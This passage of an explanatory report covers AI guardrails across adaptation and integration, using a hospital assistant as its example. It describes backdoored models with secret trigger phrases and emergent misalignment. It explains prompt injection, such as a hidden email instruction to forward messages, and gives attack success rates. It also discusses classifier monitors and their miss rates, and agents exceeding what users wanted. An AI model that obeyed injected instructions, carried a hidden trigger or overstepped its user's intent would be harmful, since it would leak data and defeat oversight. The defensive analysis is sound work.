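Software can run the same questions through the original and adapted models and block the adapted one if its answers are much worse. This requires few resources, since a few hundred questions and an automatic judge are enough to detect a change as large as those in the first table.

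The comparison can also cover a model's internal signals. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that separates those signals into features people can try to interpret. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, even though the model's answers still showed no misalignment. The feature also distinguished all the aligned models in the main experiments from the misaligned ones.

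Such an early warning is useful because the misalignment is easy to repair. Training a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its share of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. But the comparison requires access to the model's internal signals, which a hosted model's customers don't have. The researchers also knew in advance what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and they don't know how well the method would find an unfamiliar kind.

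Tests of a model's answers can miss a deliberate backdoor. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave harmful answers to 4.2 percent of ordinary test requests, a rate that would look nearly normal. When they added a secret phrase to the requests, the rate rose to 63 percent.

### What people have to do

Adapters also need procedures, starting with a written purpose. In the World Economic Forum's framework, an adapter assesses the use and its risks before choosing a model or a method. If a hospital writes that the purpose is to "answer adult patients' questions from our leaflets", the person who collects the data knows what to leave out. The hospital may also find that it doesn't need fine-tuning because retrieval would be enough.

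The adapter should then read the developer's documentation to find out which safeguards are in the weights and which run outside them. It may also name the safety tests the developer used, which the adapter can repeat.

Repeating those tests is the most important of these procedures, and how testers run them affects the result. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo scored from 0 to 5.5 percent depending on its standing instructions, so testers should use the same instructions before and after. They should also check each category of harm separately, because harmless training weakened refusals about fraud and malicious software more than others. The tests should include some questions far from the adapter's subject, since medical questions alone could miss emergent misalignment.

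Someone other than the adapter should decide whether the results are good enough, because a person who has spent two months on a model will find it hard to reject. The EU's code of practice for developers of the most powerful models separates similar roles. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), these developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Most adapters fall outside the code, but even in a small company, a colleague from another team can set the limits before testing begins and sign off on the results.

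Version records make it possible to check the decision later. They should identify the exact original model, the training data, the settings, the test results and the person who accepted them. The settings matter because a larger step size can turn a mild loss of refusals into a severe one. If the original developer later announces a fault, the adapter can use the records to find every affected version. Bengio and colleagues describe new methods for determining whether one model was fine-tuned from another, which may help when an adapter has kept no records or hasn't disclosed the source.

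### When EU law treats an adapter as a provider

The European Commission uses a threshold of one-third of the original training compute as a proxy for whether an adapter has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, calls the threshold an "indicative rule of thumb". The Commission's own FAQ is firmer and treats crossing the threshold as the specific case in which an adapter becomes a provider.

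An adapter often doesn't know how much compute the original training took. If it can't estimate this either, a fixed limit applies, according to the law firm Freshfields. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

The one-third threshold appears to remain in force. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary last updated that October, but there is no sign that the threshold changed.

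The compute threshold is a poor guide to how much safety a model loses in adaptation. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, and someone else fine-tunes it on 100 examples of 200 tokens each, in five passes. The fine-tuning processes 100,000 tokens. For a model of fixed size, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning uses about one 150-millionth of the original compute. Fine-tuning of about that size removed most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals.

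There is still a case for a high threshold, because a lower one would impose a developer's paperwork on thousands of small firms, most of which do nothing dangerous. Requiring firms to repeat the safety tests after any fine-tuning would address the problem more directly than lowering the threshold, and would cost them much less.

### Drift monitoring

The World Economic Forum places drift monitoring in adaptation, although it compares a model's performance after launch with its earlier performance. A hospital could check whether patients now ask about different things, whether the model refuses or gives long answers more often, and whether pharmacists find more errors in a sample of answers. The first two checks are easy to automate but only hint at a problem. The third measures the accuracy the hospital cares about but takes staff time.

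One common measure of a change in questions is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The sum covers every category of question. Suppose questions about children rise from 10 to 30 percent, and all others fall from 90 to 70 percent. The index is 0.2 × ln(3) + (−0.2) × ln(0.78), or about 0.27. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. A model adapted for adult patients may now be giving many answers that nobody tested, although the index doesn't show that any of them are wrong.

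The hospital has to decide in advance what happens when the index crosses the limit. Someone might review a sample of the answers about children the same day and send new questions about children to staff until the review is finished. Retraining the model on newer questions takes longer and can weaken its refusals again, so the hospital has to run the safety tests afterward.

Drift monitoring belongs only partly in adaptation. The adapter is well placed to record the model's baseline performance and propose limits for drift, because it has the test data and knows what the model is for. Without that baseline, the integrator has nothing to compare later performance against. The comparison also needs real questions from users, which exist only after launch and which the integrator usually controls.

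### Watermarking

Developers can watermark a model's output or the model itself. Bengio and colleagues describe watermarks in word choice, image pixels and audio waveforms. Developers can also put a pattern into the weights of an open-weight model, which helps them recognise copies of the model.

In a common design for text, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the software makes tokens from the favoured half slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can count the favoured tokens. Ordinary text of T tokens should contain about T/2, so the detector calculates how far the count g lies above that:

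z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 140 of 200 tokens come from the favoured half, z is about 5.7, which almost never happens by chance. If someone then rewords half the text, the untouched half still has about 70 favoured tokens but the new half has only about 50, so z falls to 2.8. A detector that requires a score of 4, to avoid flagging human writing, would miss it. It would also miss an unaltered 20-token passage in which 70% of the tokens are favoured, because z would be only 1.8.

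People can also forge watermarks, according to Bengio and colleagues, for example to make a genuine photograph look artificial. A missing mark proves little, since the text may come from a model that doesn't add one. If software adds the mark while the model is running, anyone who runs downloaded weights can skip that step.

The EU's rules on chatbots and AI-generated content took effect in August 2026 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*), so more companies now have to decide who should label a model's output. The World Economic Forum places watermarking in the adaptation stage because whether to mark output, and how visibly, depends on the use. A hospital may want to mark images it publishes but have little reason to mark a private answer about a patient's tablets.

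An adapter may know how a model will be used but can't always watermark its output. Some watermarks work by influencing which tokens the model chooses, so whoever runs the model has to apply them. For a hosted model, that is the provider, and an adapter can do it only by running the model itself. A watermark that identifies the model has to be in the weights before the developer releases them, and the developer should test whether it survives fine-tuning.

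## Guardrails in integration

An integrator adds a sign-in page, instructions, documents and tools to a model. Each addition creates a new way to cause harm and a new place to prevent it. Suppose a patient asks the hospital's assistant whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets, and asks it to move Thursday's appointment to next week. The request passes through nine steps.

| Step | What happens | What it can stop |
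|---|---|---|
| User identity | The patient signs in, and software attaches a patient number to the session | Strangers, or one patient posing as another |
| Input filter | A classifier scores the typed message | Abuse, familiar attacks, requests outside the product's purpose |
| Standing instructions | Software adds the hospital's rules, such as using only its leaflets | Many ordinary mistakes, if the model follows the rules |
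| Retrieved documents | A search program finds the ibuprofen leaflet | Answers based on old or unapproved sources |
| Model | The model drafts an answer and requests a calendar change | Requests that its training taught it to refuse |
| Tool permissions | Software checks that the appointment belongs to this patient | Access to other people's records, actions the product never needs |
| Human approval | The patient confirms the new time, and a pharmacist approves the advice | Mistakes the approver notices |
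| Output check | Software compares the answer with the leaflet | Wrong doses, private data |
| Log | Software records each step | Nothing at the time, but it helps staff find and repair faults |

The sign-in protects other patients only if the patient number goes straight from the sign-in software to the calendar software. If the model fills in the number, anyone who can get it to use a different number can see someone else's appointments.

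Standing instructions are a weak guardrail because they are only text, which the model usually but not always follows. A rule that must always hold belongs in the tool permissions, where ordinary software enforces it.

The output check comes too late to prevent some harm. If an assistant changes a calendar, for example, the change has already happened by the time the check runs on the finished answer. A product that can act therefore also needs a check on each action before it is carried out. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that the transport company Uber uses on its customer-facing agents. These filters check the user's message and the final answer, but not the actions in between.

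A useful log includes the version of the instructions, the retrieved passages and every tool request. In a hospital, such a log also stores medical information. Uber excludes raw messages from its routine measurements and, after a limited time, deletes the samples it saves for debugging.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks an assistant to summarize the inbox, it reads the hidden instructions and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't have to pick a victim.

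The attack works because the standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages all reach the language model as one sequence of tokens. Training can teach the model to give some parts more authority than others, but the separation isn't strict, and a well-written attack looks like a legitimate instruction. Ordinary software, by contrast, can keep commands and data apart, so it can store a calendar entry that reads "delete everything" without treating it as a command.

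Prompt injection becomes much more dangerous at integration, when the model gets access to private data it could leak and tools it could misuse. An attacker who fools a model that has neither gets little more than a bad answer. At the hospital, the risky material is anything outsiders can write, such as an uploaded referral letter or a web page. If the input filter scores only what the patient typed, it won't catch an attack in a letter.

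### How often injections succeed

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time, based on developers' figures for models released up to that July. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then:

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, which gives p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%

A model that resists 93 percent of prompt injection attempts can still have about a 50 percent chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. Newer models do much better on tests by the security firm Gray Swan. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic's system card, which reports results from a later set of attacks.

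| Model | Success at one attempt | Within ten | Within ten, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Assuming that attempts are independent is fairly accurate for ten attempts but not for many more. For 100 attempts against Opus 4.5, the formula gives a success rate of about 99 percent, but the measured rate was 63 percent. This is likely because some situations are easy to attack and others very hard, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one. The 6.7 percent is therefore only a rough conversion of the older result.

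Models from other developers did worse on the newer test than Fable 5.1, which attackers beat 1.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts. With the same number of attempts, they beat the best of the other models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, 9.2 percent of the time, and most of the rest between 24 and 53 percent of the time.

These low rates come from a fixed collection of attacks, chosen because they had worked on several models. Gray Swan also built an automated attacker that had practised on the same 40 programming scenarios against earlier Claude models. It got 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26 percent of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Probes that look for injected instructions cut the success rate to 2.05 percent, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 18 scenarios.

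Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's most robust model on the fixed collection, yet Claude Sonnet 5 lost only seven scenarios without the probes. An integrator comparing models should therefore look for tests in which the attacker adapts. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the exact product they are attacking and risk detection if they keep trying. These are good reasons to expect fewer successful attacks in practice, but they apply less to a popular product that an attacker can buy and practise on.

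People can also adapt their attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3 percent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model failed some of the time. Some strategies worked across several families of models, so switching supplier won't necessarily stop an attack.

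The interface through which a model acts may affect the risk as much as the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. An integrator that can connect a model to a calendar through a narrow tool therefore has good reason not to give it control of a whole screen.

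### Permissions the model can't change

Because no model resists every injection, the integrator should limit what a deceived model can do. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compares warnings in the model's instructions with controls outside the model. In the experiment, an open-weight model with only 1.5 billion parameters had to summarise text containing a hidden request to use a tool. A warning in the instructions reduced attackers' estimated chance of succeeding within ten attempts only from 99.8 to 99.5 percent. Larger models would probably benefit more from such a warning.

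In the paper's calculations, two versions of a monitor outside the model limited the rate of attack success within ten attempts to 30.7 and 7.7 percent. These figures don't depend on how well the model resists attacks. With a compromised model, however, the better monitor's rate rose from 7.7 to 23.1 percent, so outside controls also need careful design.

The simplest control is to leave out tools the product doesn't need. The hospital's assistant needs to find free times and move a patient's own appointment, but it doesn't need to send email or export the calendar. Software can also limit each tool's inputs, for instance by accepting only appointments that belong to the signed-in patient. An injected instruction might then make the assistant cancel that patient's appointment, but it couldn't reveal anyone else's.

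A more elaborate control, taint tracking, labels material from untrusted sources and follows it through the system. If text from an uploaded letter influences a request to use a tool, the software can block the request or ask the patient first. Asking is the better choice because some useful tasks have the same form as an attack. For example, a patient may upload a letter so that the assistant will book the scan the letter recommends, and blocking every instruction from a document would prevent this.

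Permissions can be combined with screening. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with a probe screening incoming material and a classifier screening outgoing actions. Trajectory Labs made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But without these safeguards, only 0.09 percent of attempts on the same models succeeded on average, so the result is weak evidence of how much the safeguards added. The effect of screening is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI's own automatic review cut the rate of successful attacks from 19.03 to 5.83 percent.

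### What a filter's flags are worth

Suppose harmful requests are ten times rarer than in the earlier message filter example, so that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 are harmful. The filter still catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest.

- It catches 950 harmful requests and misses 50.
- It blocks 9,990 harmless ones.
- It flags 10,940 requests in all, and 950 ÷ 10,940, or 8.7 percent, of the flags are right.

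Reviewing every flag at two minutes each would take about 365 hours. More than nine out of ten flags would be false alarms, which could teach reviewers to dismiss the real ones.

Catching more harmful requests would barely help the reviewers. Even if the filter caught all 1,000, only 9.1 percent of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-block rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would help far more. The filter would then produce about 1,950 flags, of which 950 would be correct, and reviewing all of them would take 65 hours.

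Uber reports a false-block rate below 1 percent and a miss rate below 2 percent for its production filters. At those limits and the same share of harmful requests, only about 9 percent of flags might be right. But Uber's filters can also block harmless requests outside an agent's purpose, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice. If 5 percent of requests were outside the product's purpose, about 84 percent of flags would be right at the same error rates. A filter's usefulness therefore depends on how often people send the requests it is meant to stop.

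Pal and colleagues also tested the classifier on a benchmark of messages to and from four imaginary assistants for office work, team messaging, banking and travel. They gave the classifier different descriptions of each assistant's purpose.

| What the classifier received | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
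| A refined list of permitted requests | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| A list of forbidden requests | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A list of forbidden requests works badly alone because it can't cover everything outside a product's purpose. Adding it to a list of permitted requests catches slightly more off-purpose requests but more than doubles the number of legitimate requests blocked by mistake.

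With the refined permitted list, the classifier missed 4.7 percent of the messages it should have blocked in the benchmark, compared with less than 2 percent in production. The benchmark is probably harder than ordinary traffic because it includes 288 requests that would be reasonable for one of the other assistants, such as asking the banking assistant to book a hotel.

Uber had to trade accuracy against speed, because users wait for both the input and output checks. The smallest model it tried took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49 to 67 percent of legitimate requests. The model Uber chose took 95 milliseconds and approved at least 99 percent, but let through 15 percent of a general set of attacks. A third model missed only 7 percent of those attacks but took 150 milliseconds, which was too slow for Uber's target.

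A classifier's error rate can leave out requests refused for other reasons. Uber's system rejects prompts that are too long for the classifier, which make up 2.1 percent of production traffic. If the application treats these prompts as blocked, more people will lose an answer because of length than because of a wrong classification, so an integrator should count both kinds of refusal.

Even an accurate filter needs regular checking. The share of messages it blocks doesn't show how many it blocked wrongly. At Uber, a stronger model judges real examples without seeing the filter's decision, and independent reviewers then examine the cases where the two disagree and some where they agree. If reviewers examined only the disagreements, they would miss mistakes that both models made.

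### How well people approve actions

Human approval protects users only if the approver is paying attention. Claude Code used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

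Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic classifier.

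| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 percent. Requiring both to approve would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier did alone. If the testers' detections had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed rather than six, so the same commands may have been hard for both to detect.

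Testers also became less attentive over a session. They blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's block rate didn't change.

The study probably somewhat understates how well people would do on their own work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also designed the study and sells the alternative. But its other figures also suggest that human approval is a weak check. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set up rules that approve some commands automatically, and almost all of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without a classifier, those users would often have no check at all.

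### An automatic substitute

Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, decides in three steps whether to allow each action. Software always allows tools that can't change anything, such as text search. It also allows edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can review and reverse them later. A classifier decides on all other actions.

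The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. In Anthropic's March tests, the second stage reduced the share of 10,000 real actions that were wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. However, it raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent.

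When the classifier blocks something, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, so a false block usually means one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to take over.

Results vary widely with the test. After Apollo Research attacked auto mode's classifier and Anthropic strengthened it, the share of Apollo's artificial attacks that it missed fell from 12 percent to 7 percent. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 ambiguous situations in which auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped. Many of those actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. An edit may be easy to reverse, but other software can act on the changed file before that happens.

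Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

### Where people still help

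Most of the classifier's misses in March occurred when it correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of changes may not want it to overwrite the shared history. The user knows what they agreed to, so asking them is worthwhile if the question is clear and they don't get too many others.

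People also pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. Claude Code users rejected only 3 percent of requests about single actions but 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. Plans come up less often and describe the whole task, so they are easier to compare with what the user wants. These rejections show that users don't approve everything automatically, but not that they catch dangerous steps in a plan.

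At the hospital, the patient can confirm a change such as "Move your appointment to Tuesday at 10?" in a second, and has good reason to check for mistakes. Unusual advice about medicines should go to a pharmacist for approval, with the leaflet and the patient's question on the same screen. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Reviewing changes to the instructions

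The standing instructions are short and easy to edit, and one change can affect every conversation at once. Two incidents at xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot on the social network X, show how this can go wrong.

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions of xAI's chatbot, Grok, without authorisation. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI already required a review of such changes, but said in a statement reprinted by VentureBeat that the review "was circumvented in this incident". According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), an xAI co-founder had also blamed an employee's unapproved change for an episode that February.

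The review failed because an employee could bypass it and put a change into use. A technical control can prevent this by making the live system accept only instructions that a second person has approved. xAI promised additional checks to prevent unreviewed changes, said it would publish Grok's instructions, and set up a team to respond to bad answers at any hour.

Less than eight weeks later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". The cause this time was a software update on the night of 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the update had restored old instructions. One told Grok to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, so it repeated the hatred in extremist posts.

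A reviewer who looks only at edits to the instructions could easily miss a fault like this, because the update changed the code that assembles them. The reviewer has to check the complete text that reaches the model. Even then, an instruction to match a post's tone looks harmless, so the developers would have had to test it on hostile posts to see the danger.

The update stayed live for 16 hours, until about three in the afternoon. xAI says it noticed the bad replies that morning and began investigating immediately, so the faulty version ran for at least three more hours. xAI found the responsible lines by running experiments with different instructions. It would have been safer to restore the previous version before running these experiments.

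The incident also affected the next version of Grok through web search. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), that version had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" joke. xAI changed the instructions again. An integrator that lets a model search the web should therefore check what the model finds about the product, especially after a public failure.

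Uber's procedure for changing its filters is also a useful model for changing standing instructions. Staff edit a copy of the active version and test it on clear cases, attacks and samples of real traffic. They keep the examples that prompted the change separate from those used to judge it. An independent person approves the new version, which then runs in shadow mode, where its decisions don't affect users, and later on a limited share of traffic. If something goes wrong, Uber restores the earlier version.

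The same review should cover model changes, because instructions written for one model may not suit the next. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has separate advice on approval rules and on instructions written for earlier models. The integrator should repeat its tests when the provider replaces a model, even if the integrator's own instructions are unchanged, and keep monitoring for drift afterwards.

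### Reviewing the whole product before launch

Each part of an AI system can pass its own tests and still fail when combined with the others. An input filter may work well on typed questions, and a model may read letters accurately, but a letter that contains an attack goes untested until the two are combined. The launch review is the first chance to test the product that users will receive.

Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, suggest asking which risks the filters don't cover, how consistently they work, what evidence supports them and what happens when they fail. These are good questions, although the three work for a company that manages AI risk and so have an interest in the answers. They also describe filters as mostly simple word checks, which doesn't fit Uber's system. They warn that red teaming concentrates on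 people trying to break a product and so misses most faults in ordinary use. For example, a patient's normal question about a medicine may produce a plausible but wrong answer that contains no forbidden words.

For the hospital's assistant, a launch review could include these tests:

- A tester signs in as one patient and tries to see another patient's appointments.
- Someone hides an instruction in an uploaded letter and checks whether any tool obeys it.
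- Pharmacists grade several hundred answers to common questions, including some about children.
- Engineers switch off the output check to confirm that the product stops answering about doses.
- Staff time how long it takes to withdraw a tool or restore earlier instructions, at night as well as during the day.
- Someone who didn't build the product uses the log to reconstruct a complaint.

The hospital should set the pass marks before it sees the results, as with a model's release gate, and name the person who can refuse the launch. The reviewers can rely partly on the provider's test results and classifiers, but they can't rely on them for the hospital's own calendar and leaflets.

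Even after the assistant passes the review, the hospital can launch it gradually. In 2016, users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into racist and antisemitic statements within 24 hours of its public release (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). The hospital could start with one clinic, keep the calendar tool read-only for the first two weeks, and have staff make the changes patients ask for. Before letting the assistant move real appointments, the hospital could compare its proposed changes with those the staff made to see how often it would have been wrong.

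## Which risks each phase can address

A hospital can stop its assistant from showing one patient another's appointments, but it can't remove dangerous biology from the model's training data. The model's developer can remove the biology but has never seen the appointments. Five questions help to decide where a guardrail belongs:

1. Who can act in this phase?
2. What do they know by then?
3. Does the guardrail travel with every copy of the model?
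4. Can anyone undo a mistake?
5. What does the guardrail cost, and who pays?

The answers change as the model moves from one party to the next.

| | Building | Release | Adaptation | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Developer | Developer or hosting provider | Adapter | Integrator |
| What they know | The model's general abilities | Test results and, for a hosted model, how customers use it | The task and its data | The users, documents and tools |
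| Travels with every copy | Yes, though further training can weaken it | Only while the model stays hosted | Only with copies of the adapted model | No, it covers one product |
| Undoing a mistake | Often means retraining | Quick for a hosted model, impossible for published weights | Return to the earlier version | Usually quick, except for actions already taken |
| Cost | High, but one payment covers every product | A little for each message, plus staff | Moderate, and repeated after each round of training | Separate for each product |

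A guardrail added later can draw on more knowledge, but it protects fewer products.

### Where to act on seven risks

The table below applies the questions to seven risks. For each risk, it lists the phase in which to act first, the best technical and the best procedural guardrail, and a later phase that can catch some of what those guardrails miss.

| Risk | Act first in | Technical guardrail | Procedural guardrail | Backup |
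|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | Building | Filtering the training data | Expert review of what the filter removed and what the model still knows | Release: classifiers, if the model is hosted |
| Bad dispositions, such as deceiving users | Building | Training on good behaviour with reasons | Release gate that can reject a model for its behaviour | Adaptation: repeated safety tests |
| Harm during testing | Building | Isolation with an automatic stop | A named person who must confirm that the run has stopped | None |
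| Misuse by customers | Release | Classifiers on requests and answers | Checking identities and suspending accounts | Integration: the product's own user monitoring |
| Leaks of private data | Building for training data, integration for connected records | Removing personal details; access checks tied to the signed-in user | Review of data sources; a launch test that tries to open someone else's record | Integration: output check |
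| Wrong advice in a special setting | Integration | Approved documents and an output check | Experts who grade answers before launch | Use: regular samples of real answers |
| Harmful tool actions | Integration | Narrow permissions that the model can't change | Human approval of rare, serious actions | Use: logs and a way to reverse changes |

The best phase for addressing the risk from weapons knowledge depends on how the developer plans to release the model. A provider that hosts the model may prefer to rely mainly on classifiers, which it can correct within days, while a developer that publishes the weights has to address the risk through the training data.

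A very small part of the training data can give a model bad dispositions. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents can make a model misbehave when it receives a particular prompt, and that the model's size makes little difference. An integrator has no practical way to find those documents because it never receives the training data.

Private data appears under two phases because a model may repeat personal details from its training text or reveal records that the integrator connected to it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a simulated study in which GPT-4 answered messages from teenage patients and their parents. The model disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for in fewer than 1 percent of cases. At 2,000 messages a day, even a rate of half a percent would mean ten leaks a day. Software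 that withholds the confidential record from the model would prevent all of these leaks.

Most guardrails also have a role outside their main phase. RAND's guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* sorts security measures into 15 families, 11 of which appear in all four of its life-cycle phases. Access control, for example, limits who can handle the training data and later who can use the finished system. RAND warns that a gap in any phase can undermine the whole system.

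### The argument for acting early

Software engineers use the term "shift-left" for testing a product earlier in its development, because they usually draw a project's timeline from left to right. The World Economic Forum applies the idea to AI models and proposes adding guardrails at the earliest stage possible. Its reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. A fault in a model can reach everything that people build on it.
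2. The fault costs more to fix later.
3. Later parties often can't fix it themselves.
4. The developer can recognise the fault early enough to prevent it.

The Forum gives the example of personal data, which people in some countries have the right to have deleted from a model. If the developer removed the data before training, nobody has to do anything. If not, the developer may have to retrain the model, which is expensive, and adapters will struggle to keep the data out of the model's answers. Retraining also can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

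A developer may not act early even when doing so is cheaper overall. Suppose removing personal data from a training set would cost the developer $2 million, while a filter would cost each company that builds a product on the model $50,000. If more than 40 companies build products, removing the data is cheaper in total. But the developer would pay the $2 million and the other companies would get the savings, so a developer that considers only its own budget may leave the data in.

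The Forum describes three shifts, each of which moves work forward by roughly one step:

- From release to building: the developer adds guardrails while making the model, and records the facts about its data and design that others will need.
- From adaptation and use to release: the developer adds further guardrails, sets rules for use and writes documentation before others receive the model.
- From application to adaptation: the adapter adds guardrails suited to the intended use and documents them for the people who will use the application.

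The last of these is applied once the model's intended use is known, so the Forum doesn't ask developers to address every risk in training. It also says the choice should take account of how well a guardrail works in each phase, what it costs and how much it limits the model's creativity.

The fourth premise is the weakest. OpenAI didn't recognise GPT-4o's flattery before launch, and Moonshot's model learned to hack although nobody had set out to teach it. Acting early can also mean keeping data out of the model. A hospital's assistant needs some personal data, such as appointment times, but the hospital can leave them in its calendar, where the model can look them up and staff can delete an entry in seconds.

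### Harm that depends on context

Many kinds of misuse involve no fault in the model for the developer to recognise. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that safety depends largely on the setting in which people use a model, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model is safe by itself.

The main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link. A convincing phishing email might mention a project and an urgent deadline, just as a legitimate email might. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

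The example supports the more general argument that whether an answer does harm often depends on how the person uses it. The model lacks that information, and an attacker can withhold it. More safety training can't supply it, so the model will keep helping some attackers and refusing some honest users.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about disinformation. They cite research finding that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist could therefore use a model that never writes anything false. The model would summarise news stories accurately, and the propagandist would add the misleading context afterwards.

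Some researchers conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For instance, email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They still think red teaming and safety training have some use.

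Later evidence supports their argument better for hacking than for biology. Hacking relies on ordinary programming skills, and Moonshot's filter removed only about a sixth of what its model had gained. On biology, they argued that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering to be sure of not helping a terrorist, but the filtering experiment in *Deep Ignorance* removed much specialised knowledge without a measurable loss of general knowledge.

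Missing context doesn't explain a model's own bad behaviour either. Claude Mythos 5 attacked just as often when the UK AI Security Institute told it that its target was a real person outside the test, so training has to address the fault.

### Risks that nobody can recall

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that ruling out either doesn't help. This is sensible, but a developer still needs a way to decide where to put each measure.

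Which phase can address a risk depends partly on whether anyone could act later. Defences outside a model work only if someone who wants to prevent harm controls the place where it would happen. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The people who make this material run the software themselves, so there is no provider to block a request or close an account.

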